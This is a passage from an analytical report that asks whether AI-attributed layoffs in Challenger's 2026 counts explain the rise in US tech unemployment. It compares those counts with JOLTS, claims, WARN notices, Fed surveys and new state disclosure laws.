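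If this inference is right, Dell accounted for about 70% of the AI-cited cuts in March. Without Dell's cuts, AI would have ranked fifth among the month's reasons, behind closings, restructuring, market and economic conditions, and cost-cutting. Total announced cuts would have been about 49,600, up 3% from February instead of 25%. The headline that AI was the top reason for job cuts would then depend on Dell's headcount over the previous year.

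Challenger noted in its March report that Oracle had reportedly begun layoffs late in the month but had not released a total. The March count could therefore include all of Dell's departures from 2025 while leaving out most or all of a large layoff at Oracle.

### Procter & Gamble's cuts to 2030

Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, said in November 2026 that it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld reported that Challenger counted 16,807 announced job cuts at consumer products companies that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier and the industry's highest count since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380.

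Challenger did not publish the number it entered for Procter & Gamble, but the two jumps suggest that this number made up most of both totals and that Challenger again assigned the cuts to the headquarters' location. Product supply covers manufacturing and distribution, which Procter & Gamble does in many states and countries. The range is wide, since a 30% reduction is 50% larger than a 20% one.

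The total for all industries rose 71% from October to November, to 75,321, and this plan probably accounted for much of the increase. Even if Procter & Gamble accounted for every cut in Ohio, it would cut only about 330 jobs a month if it spread them evenly over four years. Retirements and resignations could cover some of those, and the company could change its plans before 2030. Most of the people affected by November's announcements still had their jobs in November and December, so unemployment figures for those months would not count them.

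Repeated announcements can also cause double counting. CME Group (2026) reports that Procter & Gamble was also one of the two companies behind the 10,057 consumer products cuts in August 2026. If the August and November plans overlap, the year's total may include some jobs twice.

### JOLTS, unemployment claims and WARN notices

Other sources come closer to measuring layoffs. The BLS Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) collects data on job openings, hires and departures from about 21,000 workplaces each month. Its estimate of layoffs and discharges covers everyone whose employer ended their job during the month. The US Department of Labor publishes weekly counts of initial claims, which are new applications for unemployment benefits.

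Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, employers with 100 or more workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. They send WARN notices to the workers or their union, and to the state and local government. This requirement usually applies when at least 50 people at one site will lose their jobs. If the site isn't closing, they must also make up at least a third of its workforce or number at least 500. Some states have stricter rules.

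| Measure | What it includes | What it misses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced cuts (Challenger) | Public plans and past reductions, including buyouts and some vacancies | Most small or unpublicised layoffs | 60,620 in March 2026 |
| JOLTS layoffs and discharges | Dismissals at US workplaces of any size, including firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs | Resignations, retirements, the worker's occupation, the employer's reason | About 1.7 million a month in 2024 and 2025 |
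| Initial claims | New applications for benefits, including some that states reject | People who don't apply, most independent contractors | Mostly 200,000 to 250,000 a week in 2024 and 2025 |
| WARN notices | Planned closings and mass layoffs at named US sites, usually with dates | Small employers, small or scattered layoffs, most voluntary departures | No official national total |

If JOLTS layoffs total 1.7 million a month, the 60,620 announced cuts equal about 3.6% of them, and the 15,341 cuts attributed to AI equal about 0.9%. These shares would change much only if the JOLTS estimate for March 2026 were well outside its usual range. At 1.5 million layoffs they would be 4.0% and 1.0%, and at 2 million they would be 3.0% and 0.8%. March's announced cuts equal about a quarter of the new unemployment benefit claims in a typical week.

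The shares are small because most dismissals never become news. Restaurants, building contractors and shops let people go every day, in good years and bad, and JOLTS counts these dismissals. Challenger mainly counts decisions by large organisations. Those decisions may be a better guide to where the economy is heading than an ordinary month's turnover, and Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026) examines whether they come before a rise in actual layoffs.

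Not every announced cut becomes a JOLTS layoff in the same month, so 3.6% compares the size of the two counts and does not measure the share of layoffs that employers announced. In Dell's case, JOLTS counted employees dismissed in the United States as layoffs in the months when they left, those who resigned as quits, and those who retired as other separations. It did not count those who worked abroad. The same limit applies to AI-cited cuts, so the 0.9% figure is also a comparison of size and not an estimate of the proportion of layoffs that AI caused.

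Unemployment claims don't show exactly how many people were laid off or when, because a dismissed worker may wait for severance pay to run out before applying, or never apply. They also measure something different from the Challenger report. Individuals file claims after they lose work, while Challenger records employers' job cuts as they become public, often before anyone has left. CME Group's guide is therefore wrong to call the report "basically a rehash of the weekly jobless claims report".

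WARN notices are more useful than Challenger's count for the argument about March, because they usually name a US site and a date. The unofficial tracker WARNact collects them from state agencies. Another, layofftracker.us, uses only these notices as evidence, so that readers can check each entry against a state record. But a notice describes a plan, which the employer can still postpone or withdraw. Notices also wouldn't capture a decline like Dell's if it came from unfilled vacancies and many small dismissals. Adding WARN notices to Challenger's total could count some jobs twice, because the firm may use the same notices.

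### Were the cuts carried out, in the United States, on tech workers?

Inferring tech unemployment from announced job cuts requires all three premises to be true. EconoFact's *Fact Check* (2025) warned that announcements may differ from the layoffs that occur. For March 2026, cancelled plans are probably a smaller problem than timing. Dell's reduction was complete, and nothing suggests that employers abandoned most of the others. But the largest technology entry describes jobs that were already gone before February, so the premise is wrong about when many of the cuts took effect.

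The evidence that the jobs were in the United States is weak. Challenger selects US-based employers and assigns every cut to a state in its tables, which makes the figures look more precise than they are. This hardly matters for a retailer with no foreign shops, but for multinational technology companies the domestic share of the cuts could be anything from a small part to nearly all.

The claim that the people affected are tech workers is the weakest part of the premise. CompTIA's counts imply that about 2.2 million of the 5.2 million people at technology companies, or roughly 42%, work in tech occupations. If tech workers made up the same share of March's cuts, they accounted for about 7,900 of the 18,720, or about 3,300 excluding Dell, whose cuts had already happened. The true number could be higher if companies are cutting programmers first, as Andy Challenger's remark about AI replacing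 coding functions implies. Banks and other employers will also have cut some tech workers. Challenger's tables don't record occupation, so the actual number can't be determined from them.

The premise is therefore only loosely true. US-based technology companies reduced their workforces over the year to March, and some of the people who left were American tech workers. This does not justify counting the 15,341 AI-cited cuts, or even the 18,720 technology cuts, as newly unemployed tech workers in March.

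This also weakens the argument sceptics base on the small rise in the tech unemployment rate, because few tech workers can have lost their jobs in the announced layoffs between the February and March surveys. Oracle's layoffs reportedly began in late March, after the survey's reference week of 8 to 14 March, so they could not have affected the 3.9% rate.

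## What it means to attribute a cut to AI

When Challenger records AI as the employer's reason for a cut, it does not test whether software now does the work or whether the employer would have cut the job anyway. Search Engine Journal's *AI Leads All Reasons For U.S. Job Cuts In March, Report Says* (2026) makes this point about the March figure and adds that companies may cite AI when their cuts are part of a broader cost restructuring. The claim that AI caused the cuts therefore depends on what employers say and how Challenger classifies it.

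### How a cut comes to count under AI

The March report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas sorts job cuts into 21 categories of reason, including one for employers who gave none. The March figures add up to 60,620, the month's total, so each cut counts under a single reason, although real decisions often have several. If a bank closes a call centre because fewer customers ring and a chatbot now answers some of those who do, the cuts could reasonably go under closing, demand downturn, cost-cutting or AI. Challenger has to choose one or split the number, and the report gives no rule for doing so.

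Some of the categories overlap. "Restructuring" and "cost-cutting" describe what a company is doing, and AI may be why it is doing it. Those two categories together had 15,240 cuts in March, 101 fewer than AI, so AI's lead over the other reasons depends partly on how Challenger defines the categories. The firm also has a separate category for "technological update (automation)", with no cuts in March and 1,353 in the first quarter. It would presumably include cuts at a company that replaces warehouse staff with conveyor belts.

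Dell never named AI as the cause of its 11,000 cuts. If Challenger counted them under AI, as seems likely, then most of the March figure does not meet the definition of an AI-cited cut and instead reflects Challenger's reading of Dell's strategy.

### Whether March was a record

Employers cited AI for 31,039 job cuts in October 2025, about twice as many as in March, so March's number was not a record. But AI was cited for a larger share of cuts in March, 25.3% compared with 20.3% in October, because October's total was two and a half times as large.

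March's 25.3% share was almost certainly the highest to date. Employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts from January to November 2025, including 6,280 in November, according to Blumenfeld. Subtracting October and November leaves 17,375 for the first nine months. Even in June, which had the fewest total cuts of those months (47,999), employers would have had to cite AI for more than 12,100 cuts, about 70% of the nine-month AI total, to exceed March's share. In 2023 and 2024 together, employers cited AI for about 17,000 of 1.48 million cuts, so a higher share in any month of those years is also very unlikely. From November 2025 to February 2026, AI's monthly share stayed below 10%.

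March was probably also the first month in which AI was the most cited reason for job cuts. Cost-cutting led in October, restructuring in November and contract loss in January. In February, closings were cited for 10,736 cuts and AI for 4,680.

According to CME Group, employers cited AI for 38,579 of 97,006 cuts in May, or 40%, exceeding both March and October in number and share. March's record depended on Dell's cuts. Without them, AI's share that month would have been about 9%, slightly below February's.

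The PDF of the March report gives a total of 107,094 AI-cited cuts since 2023, while the web version gives 99,470. Later figures confirm the web version's total. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, gives a total of 214,218 up to November 2026, with 142,393 of those cuts in 2026. That leaves 71,825 for 2023 to 2025, the same number included in the web version's total. If the PDF had been right, the November total would have been 221,842. The error barely changes AI's share of all cuts announced since 2023, which is 3.4% with the correct total and 3.7% with the wrong one.

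### Four meanings of "because of AI"

An employer that says it is cutting jobs because of AI may mean that software now does the work. For example, a company might install a system that answers most customer questions and dismiss the people who used to answer them. Most readers probably take the claim to mean this kind of replacement.

The employer may instead cut jobs because it expects software to be able to do the work soon. If that forecast is wrong, the employer may have to hire again.

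Under a third meaning, the company cuts jobs to pay for AI. It may be buying chips, renting data centres or hiring AI engineers. The people it lays off could be recruiters or headset designers whose work software has not taken over. Colleagues take on their tasks, or the company stops doing them.

Finally, a company may cite AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because sales fell or it had hired too many people. Citing AI for cuts made mainly for other reasons is known as AI washing.

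The four cases affect other workers differently. When AI replaces workers, demand for their occupation is lower for as long as the software works. Cuts that pay for AI investment should slow when that investment slows. In cases of AI washing, AI has not added to unemployment, because the employer would have cut the jobs anyway.

Four questions, taken in order, separate these meanings:

1. Would the employer have cut about as many jobs at about the same time without AI? If so, the attribution is AI washing.
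2. If not, was software already doing the workers' tasks when they left? If so, it is replacement.
3. If software was not yet doing the tasks, did the employer say which ones it expects software to take over, and by when? If so, the cut rests on an expectation.
4. If the employer tied the cut to no particular tasks, did its spending on AI rise as its payroll fell? If so, the cut probably paid for AI.

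Nobody can observe what an employer would have done without AI. Falling revenue, a lost contract or similar cuts in earlier years make it more likely that the jobs would have gone anyway. Hiring for the same jobs in a cheaper country is evidence against AI having replaced the workers. A single announcement can combine several meanings, so the questions are best asked about one group of jobs at a time.

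Human Resources Director suggests a simpler test: an AI plan "looks a lot like plain cost cutting" if the company can't name the work it redesigns. This is a useful warning sign, but it would misclassify a company that really is cutting jobs to pay for data centres, because that company has no redesigned work to name.

### Applying the test to companies that cut jobs in 2026

Meta's layoffs in Reality Labs, its virtual-reality and smart-glasses division, look most like cuts made to pay for AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked them to Meta "pivoting to artificial intelligence", and Search Engine Journal described the company as redirecting resources toward AI. Neither suggested that software had taken over headset design. It is still not certain that the cuts depended on AI, because Meta might have shrunk the division even without a better use for the money if it had lost faith in virtual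 reality.

The layoffs at Block, a payments company, and Atlassian, which makes workplace software, are harder to classify. CFi.CN lists both with Snap among the technology companies that announced large layoffs in 2026 because of AI, but that explanation doesn't settle any of the four questions, so the cuts could fit any of the four meanings. Replacement is plausible at both companies, since they employ many programmers and AI can do a good deal of programming. But software companies are also under pressure to spend more on AI. The layoffs would count as replacement only if they fell on teams whose tasks the companies' AI tools were already handling. If they fell mainly on sales or administrative staff while AI budgets grew, they would look more like Meta's.

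Some later announcements are more clearly based on what companies expect AI and automation to do than on jobs the technology has already replaced. CFi.CN reports that Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030, and that the insurer Allstate plans to reduce staff as it pursues AI efficiency projects. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, quotes Andy Challenger as saying that the consumer products makers and insurers that cited AI in November were "tying AI and automation to long-term plans for how the work gets done".

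### Andy Challenger and Elena Magrini

Andy Challenger used two of the meanings to explain the March figure. He said companies were moving money from payroll to AI, and that AI was replacing programmers at technology companies. In other industries, he said, AI "can't replace jobs completely" but "is costing jobs". He was more cautious about financial companies, which he said were also making traditional cost cuts.

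Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that labour data show no mass replacement of workers by AI. Her view is closer to Challenger's than the article's headline implies, because job cuts made to pay for AI would not count as replacement in her sense, and Challenger claims replacement mainly for programming jobs.

The AI-cited cuts are too few for labour data to show how many involved AI replacing workers. If layoffs continued at their recent rate, US employers dismissed nearly 12 million people from January to July 2026, and the 112,713 AI-cited cuts in those months equal about 1% of that total. Even if software had taken over all of those jobs, the effect would hardly show in national figures. Magrini's evidence therefore counts against mass replacement but leaves open whether AI replaced tens of thousands of people.

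### Evidence that employers cite AI too often

Employers who speak to investors have a reason to mention AI. Blumenfeld reported that Andy Challenger, commenting on January's cuts, said it was hard to tell how much AI was affecting layoffs and that "the market appears to be rewarding companies that mention it". A company can present job cuts as progress if it attributes them to AI, whereas attributing them to weak sales would mean admitting to a problem.

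A survey of 1,000 US hiring managers in early 2026 by Resume.org, a careers website, suggests that many act on this incentive. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on AI layoffs, summarises the results. Of the companies surveyed, 55% expected further layoffs that year, and 44% of those named AI as a top driver. But 59% admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it "plays better with stakeholders".

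This is direct evidence of a motive for AI washing, but it doesn't measure how common AI washing is. A manager can emphasise a reason that is true, and the answers cover hiring freezes as well as layoffs. Hiring managers also don't usually write the announcements that Challenger counts. The 59% is a share of managers, not of jobs, so it doesn't mean that 59% of the 15,341 cuts had nothing to do with AI.

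### The New York checkbox

Since March 2025, New York State has required employers filing a WARN notice to say, by ticking a box, whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, to name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They gave reasons such as economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or relocation.

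If a proportion *p* of companies making mass layoffs would tick the box, the probability that none of 160 did is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁶⁰

The probability of finding zero out of 160 is 20% for *p* = 1%, 4% for 2%, and about 0.03% for 5%. The result is therefore compatible with one company in a hundred citing automation, but very unlikely if one in twenty did. Challenger recorded AI as the reason for 5% of cuts in 2025 and 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Those are shares of jobs, and a few very large employers could account for most of them. The two sources therefore do not strictly contradict each other, but they give very different impressions of how often AI causes layoffs.

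Part of the gap may come from employers who didn't report their AI-related layoffs. National Law Review points out that New York added the box without changing its WARN statute, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure whether their use of AI counts as "technological innovation or automation", or whether to tick the box if AI was only one of several causes.

Employers may also prefer not to admit that they are replacing people with AI. Doing so risks a company's reputation, according to Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*. Companies can also take decades to reorganise fully around a new technology, the article notes. By the time the layoffs come, a manager may honestly see them as a restructuring.

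These motives are the opposite of those in the Resume.org survey, but one company can have both. It may tell investors about its AI strategy and tell the state, its workers and their union that business conditions forced the cuts. Companies are more likely to exaggerate AI's role in the public announcements that Challenger counts, and more likely to leave it out on the New York form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

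### What companies tell the Federal Reserve

Surveys by the regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, are a third source of evidence. Companies have less to gain from impressing a survey team than from impressing investors, and they risk less by answering a survey than by notifying workers of a layoff.

In August 2025 the New York Fed (2025) asked businesses in its region whether they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months. Among service firms that used AI, 1% had, down from 10% in the 2024 survey. According to TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended*, the figure was 4% in the 2026 survey, and no manufacturers reported AI-related layoffs in either 2025 or 2026.

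These percentages leave out firms that don't use AI. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) puts AI use at more than 60% of service firms in 2026, up from 40% in 2025. Multiplying the two shares implies that about 0.4% of all service firms had laid off someone because of AI in 2025, and about 2.4% in 2026. The rise is sixfold but from a very low base, and the fall from 10% to 1% among AI users a year earlier suggests that the estimates are unstable. The surveys also count firms rather than workers, so a firm that laid off one person counts as much as one that laid off thousands.

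Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond asked finance chiefs about their plans for 2026 in a larger, quarterly survey. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) reports 603 responses from the survey's regular panel between 11 November and 16 December 2025, and 145 from other finance executives by mid-January. Fortune (2026) reported that 44% planned some AI-related job cuts. Scaled up to the whole economy, the planned cuts came to about 502,000 jobs (0.4% of 125 million), roughly half of them white-collar. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest growth.

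Fortune was wrong to call the 502,000 a ninefold increase on the 55,000 AI-attributed layoffs of 2025. The 2025 number is Challenger's count of publicly announced layoffs, while the 2026 number is an estimate of the layoffs all employers planned, including employers that would never announce them. The survey gives no matching figure for 2025, so it can't show any growth.

The better comparison is with Challenger's 2026 count, in which employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November, or 28% of what the finance chiefs had planned for the full year. If companies carried out those plans, Challenger's AI count missed most of the year's AI-related job losses. Companies might have made these cuts through small layoffs, not replaced people who left, or given another reason for the cuts. The finance chiefs may also have overestimated the cuts. A forecast from 748 executives is weak evidence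 of what happened, but it suggests that Challenger's count could miss many AI-related losses, even if it also includes many cuts that AI did not cause.

### Laws and bills that require disclosure

Several states now require employers to report AI-related layoffs, or soon will, and Congress has considered it.

| Measure | What employers must report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York WARN form | Whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoffs, and which technology | In use since March 2025, without a change in the statute |
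| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether the layoffs in a WARN notice relate to AI or another technological change | In force since 1 October |
| California SB 951 | The number, occupation and location of the jobs lost to automation, the functions affected and the type of system | Signed on 30 September, takes effect in 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Each year, workers displaced, hours reduced, jobs created and positions left unfilled because of AI | Passed in June, still unsigned in early September |
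| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs at companies and federal agencies | Introduced in both chambers, not law |

Connecticut's governor signed the state's AI act on 27 May 2026, according to Boudjalis in *Connecticut's New AI Law*. Among other rules on AI in employment, the act requires employers to say whether layoffs "are related to" their use of AI. The law firm Paul Hastings describes this disclosure as an addition to the notices that federal law already requires. The phrase "are related to" could cover layoffs made to pay for AI as well as those in which AI replaces workers, but employers are left to decide how close the relation has to be.

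California's law is more precise. It covers mass layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology "replacing or automating employment positions", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The employer must list the job functions that the technology will automate and state at the top of the notice that it concerns a technology displacement. The state's Employment Development Department will publish quarterly totals. An earlier version covered only layoffs that AI caused "in whole", which employers could nearly always have denied. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the broader wording in July.

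This definition covers replacement and, because it refers to functions that the technology "will" automate, probably also cuts made in expectation of automation. A company that dismisses recruiters to pay for data centres would not have to mention AI. California's totals could therefore be well below Challenger's even if every employer answered honestly. They will also leave out small layoffs, because the state's notice rules apply only to sites with 75 or more workers and, except for closures and relocations, only to layoffs of at least 50 people within 30 days. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves those thresholds and the existing penalties unchanged. Employers therefore face no new penalty for failing to disclose that AI was a cause, although disclosing it means more paperwork.

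Giella says the California law takes effect in July 2027. It may apply six months earlier, because its text sets no delayed start and most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would collect the most useful data. It would apply to publicly traded companies and to businesses with more than 50 employees, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). These employers would report every year, even without a mass layoff, so the figures would include people who lost their jobs a few at a time. Both houses passed the bill in June, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In September, lawmakers were still pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to act on it, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to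 act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

Another New York bill, introduced in January, would deal with the checkbox's uncertain status. The State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would write the disclosure of AI or automation into the state's WARN statute. A further proposal would require 90 days of continued pay or retraining for workers displaced by automation, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations, according to National Law Review. Such rules would protect workers better, but they would also give employers a much stronger reason to attribute layoffs to causes other than AI or automation.

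Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. Under the bill, the Department of Labor would compile and publish companies' reports of AI-related layoffs. The result would be the first official national count of such layoffs, though it would still rely on employers to say what caused them.

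### Did AI cause the cuts?

The premise is reasonable if it means only that AI played some part in many of the decisions. Employers cut jobs in 2026 to pay for AI and because they expected it to do more of their work, and it has plausibly replaced some programmers. Someone who loses a job so that the company can buy chips has lost it because of AI, even if no software does that person's work.

There is no good evidence for the stronger claim that software took over the work of the 15,341 people in Challenger's March figure. Dell probably accounts for about 11,000 of those cuts, and it didn't name AI as a cause. The other 4,300 or so could fall under any of the four meanings, in unknown proportions. The figure also can't support a forecast that the same software will eliminate more jobs. New York's unticked boxes don't show that AI caused no layoffs, since employers had reasons to leave them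 blank.

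## How layoffs become unemployment, and what happened in 2026

A laid-off worker raises the tech unemployment rate only if the household survey later counts them as out of work, available and looking for a job. This can take months after the announcement, and for many people it never happens.

### From announcement to the household survey

After announcing cuts, an employer still has to choose which workers to lay off and notify them. Workers covered by the WARN Act usually get 60 days' notice, and the survey counts them as employed while they are still working. A developer given 60 days' notice on 20 March 2026 would have left on 19 May, just after that month's reference week. The June survey was the first that could count the developer as unemployed, and BLS published its results in early July.

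Employers shorten this delay when they send people home immediately and pay them for the notice period. Severance pay can lengthen it by letting people put off their job search. A laid-off worker with six months' severance counts as unemployed if they are looking for a job, but if they take the summer off first, they are outside the labour force until they start looking.

Some people whose positions are eliminated stay at the company in other roles. In a November 2025 CompTIA survey, 48% of businesses that had replaced positions with AI also moved staff to other positions, and 36% added new staff. These are shares of businesses, so they do not show how many workers kept a job.

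People who do leave can end up in several situations, only one of which noticeably raises the tech unemployment rate. The table shows how 10,000 dismissed tech workers would change the rate in each situation, starting from March's 267,000 unemployed in a labour force of about 6.85 million.

| What the 10,000 workers do | How the survey counts them | Effect on the tech rate |
|---|---|---|
| Look for work | Unemployed tech workers | +0.15 points |
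| Start a new tech job | Employed tech workers | None |
| Do paid freelance work in tech | Employed tech workers | None |
| Take a job in another occupation | Employed in that occupation | +0.01 points |
| Stop looking, retire or study full-time | Outside the labour force | +0.01 points |
| Leave the United States | Outside the survey | +0.01 points |

The last of these matters more in tech than in most fields, because many computing workers hold temporary visas. A laid-off worker on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign employees, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Those who leave the country are no longer counted as unemployed or as part of the labour force.

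The survey can also miss short periods of unemployment. Reference weeks are four or five weeks apart, so someone who loses a job after one reference week and starts a new job before the next is never counted as unemployed. Someone who is out of work for two weeks has roughly an even chance of being missed.

### Flows into and out of unemployment

The number of unemployed tech workers changes by the number who become unemployed minus the number who stop being unemployed, and dismissals are only part of the first flow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) doesn't publish these flows for tech workers, but figures on the length of unemployment give a rough idea of their size. If the total is steady, the number of people unemployed for less than five weeks is close to the number who became unemployed in the past month, and about as many must have left unemployment. The BLS's *Unemployed people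 by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment* has no line for computing jobs, but it covers professional occupations, the wider group to which they belong. In 2025, 355,000 of the 1,082,000 unemployed people in that group (33%) had been unemployed for less than five weeks, as had 37,000 of 137,000 (27%) in the information industry.

If tech workers are similar, roughly 70,000 to 90,000 of them become unemployed in a typical month, and about as many stop being unemployed. Even if every one of March's 15,341 AI-cited cuts had put an American tech worker out of work, the cuts would equal about a fifth of one month's inflow. A modest rise in hiring could offset those job losses.

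The same BLS table comes closest to measuring how fast dismissed tech workers find jobs. The median unemployed person in a professional occupation had been looking for 9.5 weeks, slightly less than the 9.9 weeks for all unemployed people. In the information industry the median was 12.5 weeks. These figures cover only the search so far for people who are still unemployed, and a survey on a single date catches long spells more often than short ones. So they don't show how long a newly dismissed developer should expect to search, but they suggest that former information workers have a harder time than most.

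In early 2026, too, the pattern looks more like people struggling to leave unemployment than like a wave of new dismissals. YCharts' *US Unemployed Persons* (2026) lists 70,000 information workers who had been unemployed for 15 weeks or more in March. That is about three-quarters of the industry's 94,000 unemployed, compared with an average of 45% in 2025. These people had been unemployed since November 2025 or earlier, so layoffs carried out in 2026 cannot be the reason. The number unemployed for that long fell to 60,000 in April. The samples are small, and most information workers are not tech workers.

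Tech industry employment fell by much less in 2026 than the number of layoffs announced. Technology companies had announced more than 155,000 cuts by the end of August, Channel Dive (2026) reported. CompTIA's first estimates for January to August, excluding June, add up to a fall in employment of only about 41,000. Hiring probably accounts for much of the difference. Some of the announced cuts were also abroad, had already happened in 2025, as at Dell, or had not happened yet.

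### The most that AI-cited cuts could have added

It is possible to calculate a ceiling for the effect of AI-cited cuts on the tech unemployment rate. Suppose that all 15,341 cuts in March had fallen on tech workers in the United States, and that every one of those workers had become unemployed at once and been counted that month. The labour force would have stayed the same size, so the increase is:

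15,341 ÷ 6,850,000 × 100 ≈ 0.22 percentage points

The tech unemployment rate often moves by more than this for no clear reason. In the monthly series that YCharts copies from BLS, the rate rose or fell by an average of almost 0.4 percentage points a month from April 2021 to May 2025, and by 0.3 points or more in 29 of the 49 months. Even the maximum effect of March's AI-cited cuts would have been hard to detect in a single month.

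The cuts after March are a better test. Employers had cited AI for 27,645 cuts by the end of March and 112,713 by the end of July, a difference of 85,068. On the same assumptions, those additional cuts would have raised the unemployment rate by 1.2 points, from 3.9% in March to 5.1% in July, if nothing else had changed.

That calculation assumes that nobody who lost a job in April had found another by July. If a third of the unemployed leave unemployment each month, as in professional occupations in 2025, then only 8 in 27 of the April group remain three months later. Employers cited AI for 21,490 cuts in April, 38,579 in May and 24,999 in June and July together. Splitting the last number evenly between the two months, the number still unemployed in July would be:

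21,490 × (2/3)³ + 38,579 × (2/3)² + 12,500 × (2/3) + 12,500 ≈ 44,300

The ceiling falls from 1.2 points to about 0.65. Sixty days' notice would not reduce it further. With that notice, the people affected by May's large announcements would have become unemployed in July and had no time to leave unemployment, so the ceiling for July would be slightly higher, at about 0.8 points.

Most of the remaining reduction comes from occupation and location. CompTIA's counts imply that about 42% of people at technology companies work in tech occupations. The share among AI-cited cuts could be higher if companies are mainly cutting programmers, or lower because many of these cuts are at companies outside the technology industry. No source gives the share of the cuts that were in the United States, so the values in the table are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range.

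| | Ceiling | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cuts falling on tech workers | 100% | 70% | 42% | 30% |
| Share of those in the United States | 100% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Share leaving unemployment each month | 0% | 27% | One third | One third |
| Points added in March by March's cuts | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Points added in July by cuts from April to July | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

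Without Dell's cuts, which probably count among the AI-cited ones but happened before February, even the ceiling for March is only 0.06 points.

The actual rise in unemployment is probably somewhere between the lower estimates and the ceiling. The argument for staying closer to the ceiling is that a dismissed developer who quickly finds a new tech job may take one that an unemployed developer would otherwise have had. If the number of tech jobs is fixed, re-employment only changes who is unemployed, and the total still rises by one for each job cut. The lower estimates assume that employers create additional jobs or that the developers who miss out on those jobs leave tech. Employers do create some additional jobs, since a company that finds a good candidate sometimes hires one more person than it had planned.

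The ceiling leaves out any AI-related dismissals that Challenger did not count under AI.

### Layoff notices and announcements as predictors

The best evidence that advance information about layoffs can predict unemployment comes from WARN notices. Pawel Krolikowski and Kurt Lunsford, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, assembled notices going back to 1990 for *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (2024). They found that when the number of workers affected in a state rose, new claims for unemployment benefits and the unemployment rate there tended to rise in the following months, and private employment tended to fall. The relationship was strongest one and two months ahead, roughly as a 60-day notice period would suggest.

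Krolikowski and Lunsford then combined the state data into a single national indicator and tested it on months not yet used to fit the model. The indicator substantially improved forecasts of changes in manufacturing employment. Factories often lay off many workers at one site, which is the kind of layoff that triggers a notice. Layoffs at software companies that dismiss remote staff, or smaller groups in several cities, would show up less in the notice data. The study also covers all workers in a state, so it doesn't show that notices predict unemployment in a single occupation.

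There is less reason to expect the same from Challenger's count, which mixes imminent layoffs with plans that run to 2030 and cuts already made. The mass federal cuts of early 2025 offer a rough test. *US Companies Cut 60.6K Jobs in March* (Taborda, 2026) reports that employers announced 172,017 cuts in February 2025 and 275,240 that March. If all 447,257 workers had become unemployed at once, the national unemployment rate would have risen by about 0.26 percentage points. CIO Dive reported a seasonally adjusted rate of 4.2% in March 2025 and 4.3% in August, a difference within the survey's margin of error.

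A drop in announced cuts did not clearly lower unemployment either. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, mainly because the federal cuts had ended. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation August 2026* (2026) put the seasonally adjusted national rate at 4.1% and described it as little changed over the year. Announced cuts are such a small share of all dismissals that even large swings in them do not move national unemployment much. They are larger relative to the workforce in tech, so an effect is more likely to show up in the tech unemployment rate.

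### The two series month by month

The next table shows the tech unemployment rate alongside AI-cited cuts. The rates come from the BLS series and CompTIA's monthly releases, some of them as reproduced in HRTech Cube's *Tech Hiring Beats Expectations, Says CompTIA Jobs Report* (2025) and by other outlets. An arrow means the number above it also covers that month.

| Month | Tech rate, 2025 | Tech rate, 2026 | Change in points | AI-cited cuts, 2025 | AI-cited cuts, 2026 |
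|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.9% | 3.6% | +0.7 | 17,375 | 7,624 |
| February | 3.3% | 3.8% | +0.5 | ↑ | 4,680 |
| March | 3.1% | 3.9% | +0.8 | ↑ | 15,341 |
| April | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.0 | ↑ | 21,490 |
| May | 3.4% | 3.1% | −0.3 | ↑ | 38,579 |
| June | 2.8% | 2.9% | +0.1 | ↑ | 24,999 |
| July | 2.9% | 2.8% | −0.1 | ↑ | ↑ |
| August | 3.0% | 3.1% | +0.1 | ↑ | About 7,400 |
| September | Below 4.0% | – | – | ↑ | ↑ |
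| October | No survey | – | – | 31,039 | About 1,300 |
| November | 4.0% | – | – | 6,280 | 20,992 |
| December | 3.3% | – | – | Under 1,000 | – |

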